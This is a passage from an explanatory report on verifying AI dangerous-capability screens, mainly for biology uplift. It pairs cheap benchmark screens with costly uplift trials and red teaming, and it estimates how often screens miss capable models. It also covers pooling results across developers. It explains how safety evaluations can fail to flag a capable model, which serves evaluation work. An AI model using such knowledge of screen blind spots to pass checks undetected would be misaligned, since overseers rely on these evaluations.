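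Paskov and colleagues' interviews in July and August 2025 help explain why there are so few trials to pair with screens. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16, for security or commercial reasons. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the results may not reflect developers' experience.

Trials are expensive to repeat for each new model. A developer can rerun a benchmark, but a new trial needs new participants, because people who have already done the task are no longer novices at it. A rigorous study of a long task can also take months or years, by which time the model and even the research question may have changed.

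The interviewees also raised several doubts about validity:

- **Changing models.** One expert noticed that what was nominally the same model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was preparing a study.
- **Changing users.** People are getting better at using AI, so studies run six months apart are hard to compare.
- **Unclear comparisons.** AI is now built into many ordinary tools, which makes it hard to choose a realistic comparison group.
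- **Narrow tasks.** A trial usually tests one route to a weapon, so a null result can't rule out help with other routes.

One expert was harsher in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), another set of interviews, calling existing trials of how people interact with AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled".

Of the remedies that Paskov and colleagues report, the most useful for paired evaluations is to keep a fixed copy of the model for the whole study. The developer should run the screen on that copy too, because otherwise the two tests might disagree only because the model was updated. Interviewees also proposed shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost of designing them and make trials easier to compare.

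### Pooling pairs between developers

Suppose the 20 unflagged models are split evenly among four developers. Each developer verifies one of its five models at random, and none of the four verified models is capable. From its own result alone, a developer can't rule out at the 95% level that its other four models are all capable, which would make 16 capable models across the four developers. By pooling their results, the developers can rule out a total of more than ten at the same level.

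This combined count is valid even if the developers use different screens, but a false-negative rate based on it would be an average across those screens, and one of them could be much worse than the others. To estimate the rate for a single screen, the developers would all have to use the same version of it with the same cutoff.

Small differences between versions of a test can affect whether it separates two models, as in a case Reed and colleagues describe with the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI reported scores of 59% for both o1 and o3 on a version where each question had one right answer to pick, so no cutoff could separate them. On SecureBio's harder version, which required models to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A cutoff of 40% would separate them on this version.

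The deep evaluations also have to test for the same danger. Zhang proposes that, before testing, evaluators describe the attacker they have in mind using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Trials with novices and trials with trained biologists could then go into separate groups. The framework by Gupta and colleagues similarly specifies who may participate, which parts of an attack the study covers and what counts as material uplift.

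Official guidance has mostly dealt with the cheap test in each pair. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, covers only automated benchmarks. In February 2026, NIST (2026) also described an international network's preliminary consensus on automated evaluations.

Evaluators can pool results without exposing dangerous material. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, suggests that evaluators consider withholding safety-critical data, adversarial techniques that could help attackers, and test questions that might leak into training data. A shared record could omit all of these and list only the model, the screen's version, score and cutoff, the model's probability of being selected for deep evaluation, and the method and verdict of that evaluation.

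A developer may have little reason to run such a study alone, since it would be paying for evidence that helps its competitors and might expose a flaw in its own screen. Paskov and colleagues suggest that public and philanthropic funders should support work that no single organisation has an incentive to do.

### Are weak models worth the experts' time?

Developers could object that experts are scarce and should examine the most dangerous models. A deep evaluation of a weak model will usually find nothing, and the same experts could have tested a frontier model or improved its safeguards.

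The objection is strong against any plan to verify most unflagged models. In the example, a developer would need 15 deep evaluations for a 95% chance of finding at least one of two capable models. But it would need far fewer to discover that its screen is very bad. The next table shows what four random deep evaluations would find among the 20 unflagged models, assuming the screen correctly flagged eight capable ones.

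| Capable models among the 20 unflagged | False-negative rate | Chance that four random deep evaluations find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 37% |
| 5 | 38% | 72% |
| 10 | 56% | 96% |

Four deep evaluations seem worth running for a good chance of detecting a screen that misses a third or more of capable models, because the developer relies on that screen for every later release. They need not all be uplift trials. SecureBio's experts spent about 22 hours testing GPT-5.5, while the laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million. A developer could begin with red teaming and run a trial only if the experts found something worrying, but this approach would miss any capability the experts overlooked.

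The study could also exclude models that are plainly too weak, such as very small ones with poor general ability, if it sets the rule before drawing the sample. The estimate would then not cover those models. The rule should not exclude small models with extra training in biology or hacking.
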